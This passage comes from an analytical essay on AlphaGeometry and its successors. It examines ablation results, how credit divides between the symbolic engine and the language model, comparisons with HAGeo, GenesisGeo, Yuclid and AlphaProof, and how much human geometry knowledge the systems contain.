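4. MA and MB are the same line, and so are NA and NC. So ∠(PB, PR) = ∠(PC, PR), which makes P, B and C collinear.

The proof needs OM = ON but not the position of O on BC. Because the engine records every dependency, traceback can identify such unused premises whenever a problem includes them, without any new idea from the language model.

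The olympiad problem requires a point on the *side* BC, but the translation requires only a point on the *line* BC. The engine has no predicate for "between B and C", so the translators had to drop that part of the goal. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge in their caption that neither the generalised theorem nor AlphaGeometry's solution guarantees that the point lies between B and C. The program therefore generalised a weaker statement than the one contestants had to prove.

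## Measuring how much each part contributes

Trinh and colleagues estimated how much each part of AlphaGeometry contributes by running incomplete versions of the program on IMO-AG-30, a method called *ablation*. This can separate the effects of the written rules, the algebra and the source of new points, but not those of the intrinsic rules, the constructions or the translations, because every version that searches for proofs works in the same specialised geometry environment.

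### The ablation on the olympiad problems

| Version | Source of new points | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| DD | None | 7 |
| DD + human heuristics | 18 hand-written templates | 9 |
| DD + AR | None | 14 |
| DD + AR + GPT-4 | GPT-4, a general language model | 15 |
| DD + AR + human heuristics | 18 hand-written templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | Language model trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
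| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | Language model trained once on all proofs | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model trained in both stages | 25 |

The calculations below use the published score of 25, although one of the 25 proofs is faulty. The paper credits the two DD rows without AR to publications by Chou's group, so those rows may describe the older list of 75 rules rather than AlphaGeometry's 43.

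Each of the human heuristics from Chou's group describes a pattern and the point to add when the pattern occurs. In an example from Duan and colleagues, M is the midpoint of AB, N is the midpoint of CD, and the program adds P, the midpoint of AD. The engine can then apply rule r06 twice. M and P are midpoints of two sides of triangle ABD, so MP is parallel to BD. N and P are midpoints of two sides of triangle ACD, so NP is parallel to AC.

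For the version with DD, AR and heuristics, Trinh and colleagues ran 250 processors for 1.5 hours, with each processor trying different sets of points from the templates. They chose this budget to match the computing time of AlphaGeometry's search. DD and DD+AR need no such budget because they stop when they reach the deduction closure.

GPT-4 received detailed instructions and examples so that it could write constructions in the engine's grammar. With its suggestions, the engine solved 15 problems, up from 14 without them. When GPT-4 had to write whole proofs in ordinary language, it solved none. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these two scores are weak evidence about current models.

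The team also tested algebraic provers, allowing 48 hours per problem. The best, Wu's method, solved ten. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) raised that score to 15, and to 21 by running the method alongside DD+AR.

### The argument that the engine does most of the work

Sicca and colleagues used these scores to explain why they rebuilt the engine and left the language model for later. They compared AlphaGeometry with the best version that has no neural network, DD+AR with human heuristics. AlphaGeometry scored 83.3% against 60% on IMO-AG-30, a gap of about 23 percentage points, and 98.7% against 92.2% on JGEX-AG-231, a gap of 6.5 points. Because they consider JGEX-AG-231, the larger set, more representative, they concluded that the engine has an "outsized importance" in AlphaGeometry.

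The numbers are right, but a gap in percentage points has to shrink when both scores approach 100%. On the larger set, AlphaGeometry solves 228 problems with the language model and 213 with the heuristics instead, so the language model cuts the number of failures from 18 to 3, or by 83%. On the olympiad set, it cuts them from 12 to 5, or by 58%. By this measure, the language model helps more on the larger set.

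The larger problem set may also favour both the heuristics and the language model. The same group of researchers produced the heuristics and the problem set, so the heuristics may suit these problems unusually well. The language model may have benefited from the small overlap between its training data and the set.

Another difficulty is that the comparison counts the heuristics as part of the symbolic side, although they are separate from the engine and propose points, as the language model does. The engine alone solves 14 olympiad problems, and adding the heuristics raises the total to 18. The comparison supports the claim that an engine with hand-written templates solves most moderately difficult problems.

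*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, by contrast, calls the language model key to the original program's success, because it raised the score from 14 to 25. Results on the hardest problems support this view. Of the problems AlphaGeometry solved, human contestants scored lowest on Problem 6 of 2000, Problem 3 of 2015 and Problem 6 of 2019. Trinh and colleagues report that all three required exceptionally long proofs and points added by the language model. Among the easier problems, human scores had almost no correlation with the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs. An average over mostly easy problems will therefore understate how much the points the language model adds matter on the hardest ones.

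AlphaGeometry2 shows the same pattern on a wider set of 50 olympiad problems. Its engine solves 16 unaided, and the full system solves 42. With no search and only their single most likely suggestion, the language models solve two of the other 26. With 32 varied suggestions, they solve nine. The rest require a search in which the engine tests many combinations of suggestions, so some of the success usually credited to the language model is due to that search.

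### Why the shares cannot be added

Any division of credit based on the ablation depends on the order in which the parts are added. If the engine comes first, 14 of the 25 problems are credited to it and 11 to the language model.

AlphaGeometry uses its language model only to propose points, so it can't prove anything without the engine. The engine alone solves 14 problems, and adding the language model solves 11 more. The language model alone solves none, and adding the engine solves all 25. The contribution measured for each part therefore depends on which is added first. Removing parts from the full system doesn't divide the credit cleanly either. Removing the language model loses 11 problems and removing the engine loses 25, for a total of 36, more than the 25 the full system solved.

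The heuristics and AR allow a fairer test, because each of them can be added to DD without the other:

| | No new points | Human heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 7 | 9 |
| DD + AR | 14 | 18 |

DD solves seven problems alone and 18 with AR and the heuristics. Adding AR first solves seven more problems, and then adding the heuristics solves another four. In the reverse order, the heuristics add two and AR adds nine. AR's share of the improvement is therefore 64% or 82%, depending on the order. If the separate gains of seven and two simply added up, the total would be only 16.

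The two extra problems make sense, because a new point is useful only if the engine can derive something from it, so a stronger engine makes good points more useful. In the proof about altitudes, the points D and E produced two circles, but AR had to combine the resulting angle equations to reach the goal.

The Shapley value, a standard remedy from game theory, averages the credit over all possible orders. It credits AR with eight problems and the heuristics with three, and the engine with 19.5 and the language model with 5.5. These figures add up to the total only because the method divides the joint effect equally between the parts, which the experiment doesn't require.

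The paper also gives no score for AlphaGeometry with its language model but without AR, which would show how much of the final result depends on the algebra. Every version with a trained language model was trained on data that DD+AR produced. Without the engine there would have been nothing to train on, so removing it only at test time understates how much the language model depends on it.

### How the engine's proofs train the language model

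The scores for the two training stages give some evidence of that dependence. The first stage uses all the synthetic proofs, most of which consist only of the engine's deductions. The second uses only the proofs with auxiliary points.

Skipping the first stage reduced the score from 25 to 21. The model never has to write deductions during the proof search, but practice at predicting them seems to have improved its choice of points. Trinh and colleagues connect this to the need for points that suit the particular engine. A model that can predict what the engine would derive from a figure is better able to choose a point that lets the engine derive more.

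If this explanation is right, the human-written rules influence the language model as well as the engine. The rules also determine which auxiliary points the data generator discards as unnecessary, so a different rule file would leave different points in the data.

The version without pretraining was trained for only 1 million steps, while the full model had 10 million steps of pretraining and then another 1 million, so shorter training may explain some of the four lost problems, rather than the missing deductions. A cleaner test would train a model for 11 million steps on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary points.

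Even the shorter run would have covered the 9 million proofs at least 28 times, since it lasted a million steps and each step used at least 256 sequences (16 per processor core on a group of 16 chips). Too little variety in the data therefore seems a more likely problem than too little repetition, and the engine's deductions supplied much of the missing variety.

Four problems is also a small difference. If the two models disagreed on exactly those four problems, and each disagreement was equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Three unrelated restrictions also each reduced the score to 21: training on 20% of the data, keeping eight sequences of constructions during the search instead of 512, and searching for two rounds instead of 16. AlphaGeometry seems to solve about four of the problems only when no part of it is restricted.

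Without the second training stage, AlphaGeometry solved two fewer problems. That stage probably helped by changing the balance of the data, since only 9% of the original examples involve adding an auxiliary point. AlphaGeometry2 uses a single training stage, and proofs with auxiliary points make up about half of its data.

### HAGeo: adding points without a neural network

The AlphaGeometry paper compared its language model against fixed templates and GPT-4, but not against random guessing. Duan and colleagues published a comparison with random guessing in December 2025, along with HAGeo, which chooses points by simple geometric heuristics and runs on CPUs without a neural network.

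HAGeo uses a new version of DD+AR. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, it treats lines and circles as separate objects and allows two names for the same point. The team rewrote the slowest deduction rules and their implementation. On the same machine, the average running time on the olympiad problems fell from 42.77 to 1.75 seconds, a speedup of about 24 times. Without any added points, the new engine solves 15 of the 30 problems, only one more than AlphaGeometry's engine.

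If the engine fails, HAGeo adds points in up to six rounds and runs the engine again. If that attempt fails too, it returns to the original figure and tries another set of points, up to 4,096 times per problem. The random version chooses a construction and the objects to apply it to at random. The heuristic version looks for points with a special position in the drawn figure:

- a point where at least three lines or circles meet
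- the midpoint of a segment, if it lies on another line or circle
- the reflection of one point in another, if it lies on a line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular, if it also lies on another line

HAGeo calculates all such candidates from the coordinates and picks among them at random. It also includes some random constructions for variety. When an existing point lies on several lines and circles, HAGeo can construct it again under a second name, which gives the engine another way to reason about it.

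The experiments ran on a machine with 64 processor cores. Each run of the engine was limited to 60 seconds, and the whole set of olympiad problems to 1.5 hours.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| HAGeo's engine alone | 15 |
| Engine + random points | 25 |
| Engine + HAGeo's heuristics | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry, corrected score | 24 |

So random points were enough to match AlphaGeometry. A former olympiad gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs for this set. HAGeo also solved a geometry problem from each of the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds.

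### Why random points work so well

Random guessing succeeds when useful points are not too rare and each guess takes little compute to test. If one random attempt in 1,000 makes a problem solvable, the chance of at least one success in 4,096 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 98%. If only one attempt in 100,000 works, the chance is about 4%. The score from random guessing suggests that useful points are not too rare in many of the olympiad problems.

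The engine is fast enough to make this many guesses practical. At 1.75 seconds per run, 4,096 attempts on each of 30 problems take about 56 minutes on 64 cores. With AlphaGeometry's 2024 engine they would take almost 23 hours, so random guessing would have looked much less promising. Both times are rough estimates, because added points slow the engine down and solved problems stop early.

The budget of 64 cores for 1.5 hours is 96 core-hours, well below the 375 processor-hours that DeepMind allotted to the old heuristics. The faster engine makes up much of that difference. The templates are also more restrictive. Duan and colleagues say the templates are weak because they are fixed rules. Baeta and Quaresma describe the original method as one in which a new point could not depend on an earlier new one, whereas later rounds in HAGeo can use points added in earlier rounds.

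### Results on harder problems

Because most of IMO-AG-30 is relatively easy, Duan's team assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 competition problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Its average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. The table lists the number of attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
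|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

Choosing points well matters more here than on the olympiad set. With 2,048 attempts, the heuristics solve 59 more problems than random points do. Giving the random version four times as many attempts adds only 14 problems, so at this scale the heuristics help much more than extra attempts.

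AlphaGeometry's language model also provides guidance, but in this test it did no better than random points at any level of difficulty. This is the strongest evidence against the language model, but it needs careful interpretation because AlphaGeometry had to run with its own slow engine, which averages 42.77 seconds on the olympiad problems even without added points. With a limit of 60 seconds per run, many of its attempts probably ran out of time.

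The team also reduced AlphaGeometry's search from 512 sequences of constructions to 16, and from 16 rounds to 8, to fit the hardware. AlphaGeometry still had a reasonable budget, with a graphics processor for the language model and 1.5 hours for each of its two stages. But the table compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how AlphaGeometry's language model would perform with HAGeo's engine. Testing that combination would isolate the value of learning.

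The results show that the neural network was not necessary for a score of 25. HAGeo fails on only two of the 30 problems, so it must solve at least one of the three on which human contestants scored lowest. Problems this hard need added points, but those points don't have to come from a language model.

HAGeo's solution to Problem 6 of 2008 shows that the engine contributes too. The program adds two points, both feet of perpendiculars. Added points alone could not complete a valid proof, because the facts in AlphaGeometry's translation don't distinguish external from internal tangents. HAGeo uses the same translation, so the missing information must come from elsewhere in its system, such as its construction for external tangents or the drawing.

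### Are HAGeo's heuristics human knowledge?

HAGeo's heuristics contain human knowledge, because people chose the kinds of point to consider and decided that a point on several lines or circles is worth adding. Duan and colleagues present this preference as the way people usually choose auxiliary points.

But the heuristics contain much less geometry than the 18 templates. Each template specifies in advance which point goes with which configuration, while HAGeo favours coincidences in general and finds the particular ones by measurement. In one of the team's examples, H is the orthocentre of triangle ABC, and the program selects the midpoint of AH because it lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. This is part of the nine-point circle theorem, but the program doesn't need the theorem because it can use the coordinates to check that the point is on the circle.

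HAGeo uses the drawing to decide what to try next as well as to check conditions, which makes the drawing more important. The engine still has to prove the goal, so a misleading coincidence in the drawing wastes an attempt but doesn't become a premise.

The random version contains less human guidance, but it still chooses from a list of constructions that people wrote, including one that adds a point to form an equilateral triangle with two existing points.

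## Changing or removing the engine and seeing what happens

After AlphaGeometry's release in January 2024, some teams added rules to its engine, some rebuilt it, and others solved geometry problems without a symbolic engine. This work serves as a set of experiments on the engine's human knowledge, although most teams changed several things at once.

### Six famous theorems and two facts about circles

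Sicca and colleagues first added well-known theorems to Newclid's engine, hoping it would solve more problems. Rules r43 to r48 cover the theorems that a triangle's altitudes, angle bisectors, perpendicular bisectors and medians each meet at one point, along with Simson's line and Pappus's theorem. Some existing proofs became shorter, but the engine solved no new problems in IMO-AG-30.

Part of the reason is probably that the engine already had some of this knowledge. The constructions for the orthocentre, incentre and centroid include the fact that the third line passes through the point, so a problem that uses them doesn't need the rule. The rule for Pappus's theorem, by contrast, has eight premises about nine points, and few olympiad figures contain that whole configuration.

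Testing the engine on small problems was more productive. It turned out to lack two elementary facts:

- r49: If O is the centre of the circle through A, B and C, and D also lies on that circle, then OA = OD.
- r50: If A, B, C and D lie on a circle, OA = OB, OC = OD, and AB is not parallel to CD, then OA = OC.

The first is almost just the definition of a circle. The original file had only its converse, r01, under which four points at the same distance from O lie on a circle. The second holds because the perpendicular bisectors of two non-parallel chords meet at the centre.

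### Problem 1 of the 2008 olympiad

These two rules made it possible to finish a problem that AlphaGeometry had only half solved. ABC is an acute triangle whose altitudes meet at H, and D, E and F are the midpoints of BC, CA and AB. The circle centred at D through H meets the line BC at A₁ and A₂. Likewise, the circle centred at E through H meets CA at B₁ and B₂, and the circle centred at F through H meets AB at C₁ and C₂. The task is to prove that A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂, C₁ and C₂ lie on one circle.

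IMO-AG-30 splits the task into two entries. AlphaGeometry proved the first, that B₁, B₂, C₁ and C₂ lie on a circle, using the reflection of H in the line EF. It failed to prove the second, that C₁, C₂, B₁ and A₁ lie on a circle.

Sicca and colleagues restored the single goal and extended the language model's idea by symmetry. They added O₁, O₂ and O₃, the reflections of H in EF, DE and DF, and then O, the centre of the circle through C₁, C₂ and B₁. With these four points, Newclid found a proof of 209 steps. In outline, it runs as follows:

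1. EF is parallel to BC, so O₁ lies on the altitude from A. The circles around E and F both pass through H and O₁. Similar triangles give AB₁ · AB₂ = AH · AO₁ = AC₁ · AC₂, which puts B₁, B₂, C₁ and C₂ on one circle.
2. The same argument at B, with O₃, puts A₁, A₂, C₁ and C₂ on one circle.
3. O is the centre of the first circle, so r49 gives OB₂ = OC₁.
4. O is equally far from B₁ and B₂, and so is E, so EO is perpendicular to CA. Likewise, FO is perpendicular to AB. It follows that DO is perpendicular to BC, and since D is the midpoint of A₁A₂, OA₁ = OA₂.
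5. By r50, O is also the centre of the second circle, so OA₁ = OC₁. All six points are therefore equally far from O.

With the original rules and the same four points, the engine derived every fact it could but did not find a proof. The graph can merge two circles only if they share three points, and these two share only C₁ and C₂. A person might draw the centre of the second circle and show that it coincides with O, but the original engine did not allow two points in the same place.

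The printed proof does use one of the famous theorems. In the fourth step, Newclid applies r43, the altitude theorem, to show that DO is perpendicular to BC. The original rules could also prove this. r22 gives OA = OB and OA = OC, so OB = OC, and r23 then makes DO perpendicular to BC. Here r43 shortens the proof, while r49 and r50 supply facts that the old rules could not derive from these points.

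The success is weaker evidence about r50 than it seems, because Sicca and colleagues found that they needed the rule while studying this problem. People also chose the four extra points. But the case shows that a missing rule can make good suggestions useless. A language model that proposed exactly these points would still have failed with the 2024 engine.

### What AlphaGeometry2 changed by hand

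DeepMind's own successor, AlphaGeometry2, was a much broader redesign. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* describes changes to the language, the rules, the treatment of coinciding points and the speed of the engine.

The new language can state several kinds of problem that the old one could not:

| Addition | What it expresses | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
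| `acompute`, `rcompute` | "Find this angle" or "find this ratio" | Problem 4 of 2009 asks for an angle |
| `angeq`, `distseq`, `distmeq` | Linear equations in directions, lengths or logarithms of lengths | Problem 4 of 2024 asks for two angles that add up to 180 degrees |
| Eleven locus statements | What stays fixed while other objects move | A moving line always passes through one point |
| Three or more conditions on a point | Figures that cannot be drawn one point at a time | Problem 3 of 2013 requires a circle's centre to lie on another circle |

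The last addition required a new way to draw figures. AlphaGeometry placed each point where at most two lines or circles meet. AlphaGeometry2 can start from rough positions and move all the points at once to reduce an error score, which adds the squared violations of the exact conditions to penalties for points that are too close together. A second numerical method then refines the result. The two steps produced drawings for 43 of 44 olympiad problems within an hour each.

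With these changes, the language covers 88% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points. For inequalities, the paper lists about 80 rules that the engine would need, nearly twice as many as the original rule file contains. Many of them concern which side of a line a point is on, or which of three points lies in the middle. The current engine takes this information from the drawing, so the length of the list gives some idea of how much reasoning the drawing replaces.

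AlphaGeometry2 also accepts two names for one point, which allows an indirect kind of proof. Suppose the task is to show that the intersection X of two lines, a and b, lies on a circle ω. It may be easier to start with a point on the circle, where the inscribed-angle theorem is available, so the language model suggests a new point X′ where a meets ω. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on b, then X = X′, because two different lines meet in at most one point, and so X lies on ω.

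AlphaGeometry2's rules have roughly the same logical power as AlphaGeometry's, as the developers intended. They replaced Thales's theorem with a more general theorem about central angles. They also moved the search for the essential rules into the program code, so readers cannot rely on a separate list of theorems to learn what AlphaGeometry2 assumes. However, its proofs now state the checks of orientation and of distinct points that AlphaGeometry left out.

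AlphaGeometry2's engine also finds matches faster. To find similar triangles, it computes a standard description of each triangle's shape and stores it in a table. Triangles with the same description are similar. With 20 points, the engine looks up 6,840 ordered triples instead of testing about 47 million pairs of triples. For circles, it stores each segment AB with the angle AXB formed at a third point X. If another point Y forms the same angle with AB, then A, B, X and Y lie on a circle.

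The team also rewrote the core calculation in C++. On 25 olympiad problems that the engine cannot solve alone, the average running time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4, a speedup of more than 300 times.

### Separating the redesign from the larger model

AlphaGeometry2 has a new engine and also a larger language model, which has up to 3.3 billion parameters, compared with the original's 151 million, and was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. It also runs several searches at once and shares proved facts between them. The test set contains all 45 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, split into 50 entries.

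| System | All 50 entries | IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry2, engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry2, one search | 38 | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2, several searches | 42 | 30 |

The full system's score rose from 54% for AlphaGeometry to 84% for AlphaGeometry2, a gain of 15 of the 50 entries. Most of that gain required the new formal language. The old language covers 33 entries, 30 of them in IMO-AG-30, so AlphaGeometry could represent only three of the other 20. AlphaGeometry2 solves 12 of those 20, so at least nine of its 15 additional solutions are to problems that AlphaGeometry could not represent, however good its language model.

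The size of the language model seems to have mattered much less. Larger models predicted the synthetic proofs better, but on the 50 entries the 3.3-billion-parameter model performed about as well as smaller ones. Neither training on ordinary English instead of the geometry language nor starting from a model already trained on mathematics changed the score. These variants suggested slightly different points, so combining them helped.

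After only 250 training steps, about 200 million tokens (pieces of text), one model with the new engine solved 27 entries, the same number as AlphaGeometry. This fits HAGeo's finding that random points work well with a fast engine.

The experiments do not show how much the language model and the engine each contributed to the remaining gains. Nobody reports a run of the new language model with the old engine, or of the old model with the new engine. The two parts are also harder to separate than before. AlphaGeometry's model received only the problem, while AlphaGeometry2's also receives facts that the engine has derived, facts it could derive if the goal were true, and facts that hold in the drawing.

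AlphaGeometry2 still fails on two of the 44 entries it can represent, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. The paper attributes this to advanced techniques that the engine lacks, such as inversion, which can turn lines into circles and vice versa. Proofs without those techniques may exist, but they would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

People now do less of the work of translating problems from English. Google's general language model Gemini, given several dozen hand-made translations as examples, correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems. At the 2025 olympiad, a version of the system that started from the English text solved the geometry problem in 20 seconds.

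### Different engines with the same source of points

Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating the engine's effect when they tested GenesisGeo. They gave three engines auxiliary points from the same HAGeo-style heuristics, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem, and then replaced the heuristics with their own trained models. IMO-95 is a set of 95 olympiad problems from Newclid's collection.

| Engine | Source of points | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-95 | HAGeo-409 |
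|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2 | Heuristics | 25 | 42 | 231 |
| Newclid 3.0 | Heuristics | 23 | 51 | 249 |
| GenesisGeo | Heuristics | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| GenesisGeo | Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| GenesisGeo | Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

On the two larger sets, the choice of engine mattered more than the choice between heuristics and a trained model. Replacing AlphaGeometry2's engine with GenesisGeo's raised the number of problems solved on HAGeo-409 by 39. Replacing the heuristics with the text model did not raise it, and replacing them with the model that also takes diagrams as input raised it by eight.

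Zhu and colleagues credit the difference between engines mainly to GenesisGeo's rules and equations. Speed may also have contributed. DeepMind released its engine in Python, and a slower engine would complete fewer attempts within the 60-minute limit for each problem. The comparison between heuristics and models is also approximate, because effort is measured by the number of attempts for heuristics and by the size of the guided search for models.

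GenesisGeo's rule table has 36 entries, nine of them marked as new. It keeps the inscribed-angle theorem, the tests for similar triangles and the proportion theorems from AlphaGeometry, and r49, r50, the altitude theorem and Pappus's theorem from Newclid. The new entries make circles explicit objects and let the engine conclude that two points are the same, or that similar triangles with one pair of equal sides are congruent. One of the nine, on dividing segments in a given ratio, has the same content as Newclid's r71.

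Rule r13, the theorem about the base angles of an isosceles triangle, is missing from the table, but the program still includes it as an equation. When AB = AD is known, the engine adds d(AB) + d(AD) = 2d(BD) to its algebra. This rearranges to d(BD) − d(AB) = d(AD) − d(BD), which means the angles at B and D are equal. The same list of equations includes Pythagoras's theorem and the theorem about the product of the two distances from a point to a circle along a line, so a count of written rules would miss three well-known theorems.

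GenesisGeo also produced a short proof of Problem 6 of 2008, the problem about external tangents. The proof adds two points, compared with 13 in AlphaGeometry2's proof, and an olympiad gold medallist confirmed that it is correct. The printed version lists 56 starting facts, of which 33 come from the constructions and 23 from numerical checks on the drawing. Thirteen of those checks establish that three points are not on a line, nine compare the orientations of triangles, and one concerns the order of points.

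Those extra facts matter because the translation of this problem does not distinguish external from internal tangents. GenesisGeo's equations are one way to tell them apart. For three points on a line, the engine adds AB + BC = AC only if B lies between A and C in the drawing. The external tangents of two separate circles meet outside the segment between the centres, and the internal ones meet inside it, so the two cases produce different equations. GenesisGeo takes the order of the points from a single drawing, whereas Sicca and colleagues had expected a solution to need new predicates and rules for reasoning about them.

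### Yuclid and TongGeometry

Yuclid, the engine in Harmonic's Aristotle, keeps AlphaGeometry's combination of rules and linear equations. It first finds every rule whose premises and conclusion are true in the drawing and then tries to prove those premises with algebra. According to *Aristotle*, it runs up to 500 times faster than AlphaGeometry's engine. It solves 17 problems in IMO-AG-30 without auxiliary points and gets through the whole set in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core if the drawings already exist.

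Yuclid also allows any equation in its tables to be a premise or a conclusion, whereas AlphaGeometry could take a result from its algebra only if the result fitted one of a few patterns. Yuclid can therefore express the parallelogram law, which relates the squares of the sides to the squares of the diagonals, without a special predicate.

The most unusual human choice in Yuclid was to make new rules from theorems that the engine had found and proved itself. After generating synthetic problems for the first time, Harmonic's team searched them for theorems about at most four points that the engine could prove only with an auxiliary construction, and turned several of these into rules. People chose the four-point limit and made the final selection. Like r12, such a rule stores an auxiliary construction for later use, but it did not come from a textbook. It makes the engine faster and reduces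 the number of extra points it needs, though the rule's truth still depends on the rules and algebra that people had written earlier.

According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, AlphaGeometry2's data generation starts from random figures and is designed to avoid problems written by people, whereas TongGeometry, a system from another research group, uses human expertise and the diagrams of existing problems to guide and filter what it generates. On IMO-AG-30, TongGeometry's engine alone solves 18 problems, and the full system solves all 30 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

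AlphaGeometry2 also solves all 30 without this guidance, so human problems are not necessary for a perfect score on that set. But both systems have strong engines, and the scores do not show whether the human diagrams helped TongGeometry reach its result with less training or search.

### Language models that write the whole proof

AlphaGeometry2's team also tested what its language models could do without the engine. The models had trained on complete proofs, so they could write the deductions as well as the auxiliary points. For each olympiad problem, the team collected 32 attempts and checked every step separately. The checker gave a fresh copy of the engine only the facts the step cited and the rule it named, then tested whether the conclusion followed and was true in the drawing.

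The models produced no complete proof, but most of their steps were valid, or at least correct in the drawing. Very few steps had syntax errors. Larger models did about as well as smaller ones.

A system can get a high proportion of steps right and still produce no valid proofs, because errors accumulate. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, a 100-step proof would be entirely right only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it would be entirely right 37% of the time. The engine avoids this problem by making each deduction with a fixed procedure.

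The paper takes the results as support for the idea that language models could eventually work without such tools. The results are weaker evidence that a model can work without the knowledge in the engine, because these models learned deduction from proofs that the engine generated and so still got people's rules through the training data.

General-purpose language models learn geometry from a different source. In the same paper's comparison, OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 olympiad entries. That result soon became outdated. *Aristotle* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results at the 2025 olympiad with proofs in natural language, each solving five of the six problems, including the geometry problem.

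These results show that a program can solve olympiad geometry without a file of deduction rules, but not that it can do so without human demonstrations. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe language models of this kind as benefiting directly from the human knowledge in the mathematical texts they train on. Those texts contain human-written theorems, worked problems and proofs, which AlphaGeometry's language model was never trained on.

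Other systems that reached the gold-medal level in 2025 kept a dedicated geometry engine. Aristotle passes plane geometry to a solver built on Yuclid and proves theorems in other fields in Lean. Zhu and colleagues also count ByteDance's Seed-Prover among the systems that improved on AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. *Aristotle* credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score based on formal solutions.

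### Why AlphaProof left geometry to AlphaGeometry2

DeepMind had made the same division in 2024. AlphaProof, its program that writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at that year's olympiad. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver medallist's score.

Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their olympiad benchmark because of limitations in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A Lean proof must also prove the conditions that AlphaGeometry2 reads from a drawing, and Joseph Myers had found that proving them was most of the work. The existing geometry engine was also very fast. AlphaGeometry2 solved Problem 4 of 2024 within 30 seconds by adding one point, while the combined result for the whole contest took days of computation.

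AlphaProof gets its mathematical knowledge from several human sources. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Another language model translated about 1 million problems from natural language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then practised on these statements and learned from the proofs and disproofs it found. This last stage needs no human solutions, but the original problems came from people.

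AlphaProof uses human proofs and human problems, neither of which AlphaGeometry used in training. But it assumes much less mathematics without proof, because Lean's kernel checks every theorem down to the axioms.

The 2024 obstacle has since become smaller. LeanGeo, published in 2025, added a library of competition geometry to Lean. MechGeo's 2026 olympiad proofs went further, because they need no separate list of geometry rules. Such a system still contains human geometry knowledge, but as proved theorems in a general library, and no step depends on a drawing.

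## Judging whether the claim holds

Every strong geometry prover described so far contains geometry that people worked out, so finding such knowledge in AlphaGeometry doesn't settle whether "without human demonstrations" is a fair description. A chess program has to contain the rules of chess, and nobody would count them as help from a chess player. The answer depends on what each human-made part does and why people put it there.

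### Four questions about each part

1. Does it define the task, or does it help to solve it?
2. Could the system have derived it?
3. Did people choose it with the test problems in view?
4. Does the result survive its removal?

Human-supplied knowledge counts less against the claim if it only defines the task or if the system could have derived it. It counts more if people chose it with the test problems in mind, because the score then partly reflects their knowledge of the test.

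| Part | Task or help? | Derivable? | Test problems in view? | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule r12, the angle bisector theorem | Help | Yes, with an extra point and other rules | No sign of it | No reported test |
| AR | Help | No | Suited to olympiad proofs in general | Seven problems instead of 14 without a language model; unknown with one |
| Orientation check for triangles | Both | No, the program measures it | No sign of it | No reported test; the triangle rules would need another safeguard |
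| `centroid` construction | Both | Yes, with an extra point | No sign of it | No reported test |
| `3peq` construction | Defines one problem | Yes, from basic actions | Yes, one problem in JGEX-AG-231 | IMO-AG-30 score probably unchanged, but no reported test |

Rule r12 is not part of the task, because Wu's algebraic method uses none of the 43 rules and, as Trinh and colleagues note, can in theory decide every problem in IMO-AG-30. A defender could reply that olympiad contestants must write a readable proof and may cite well-known theorems. On that view, knowing such theorems is part of the task, though other people discovered them.

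The `centroid` construction both defines a point and supplies a fact about it that the engine could have proved once another point was added. Two medians are enough to fix the centroid, but the construction also asserts that it lies on the third. To prove this, let the medians BE and CF of triangle ABC meet at G, let D be the midpoint of BC, and let H be the point such that G is the midpoint of AH. Rule r06, about the midpoints of two sides, gives FG parallel to BH in triangle ABH and EG parallel to CH in triangle ACH. BGCH is therefore a parallelogram, and r26, about its diagonals, gives D as the midpoint of GH, so D lies on the line AG. The proof needs H, which the language model would have to suggest if the construction did not assert the result.

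The construction language is also "sufficient to describe problems in IMO-AG-30", as Trinh and colleagues put it, because they selected only problems it could represent. The fit is therefore no evidence that anyone designed the language around particular problems.

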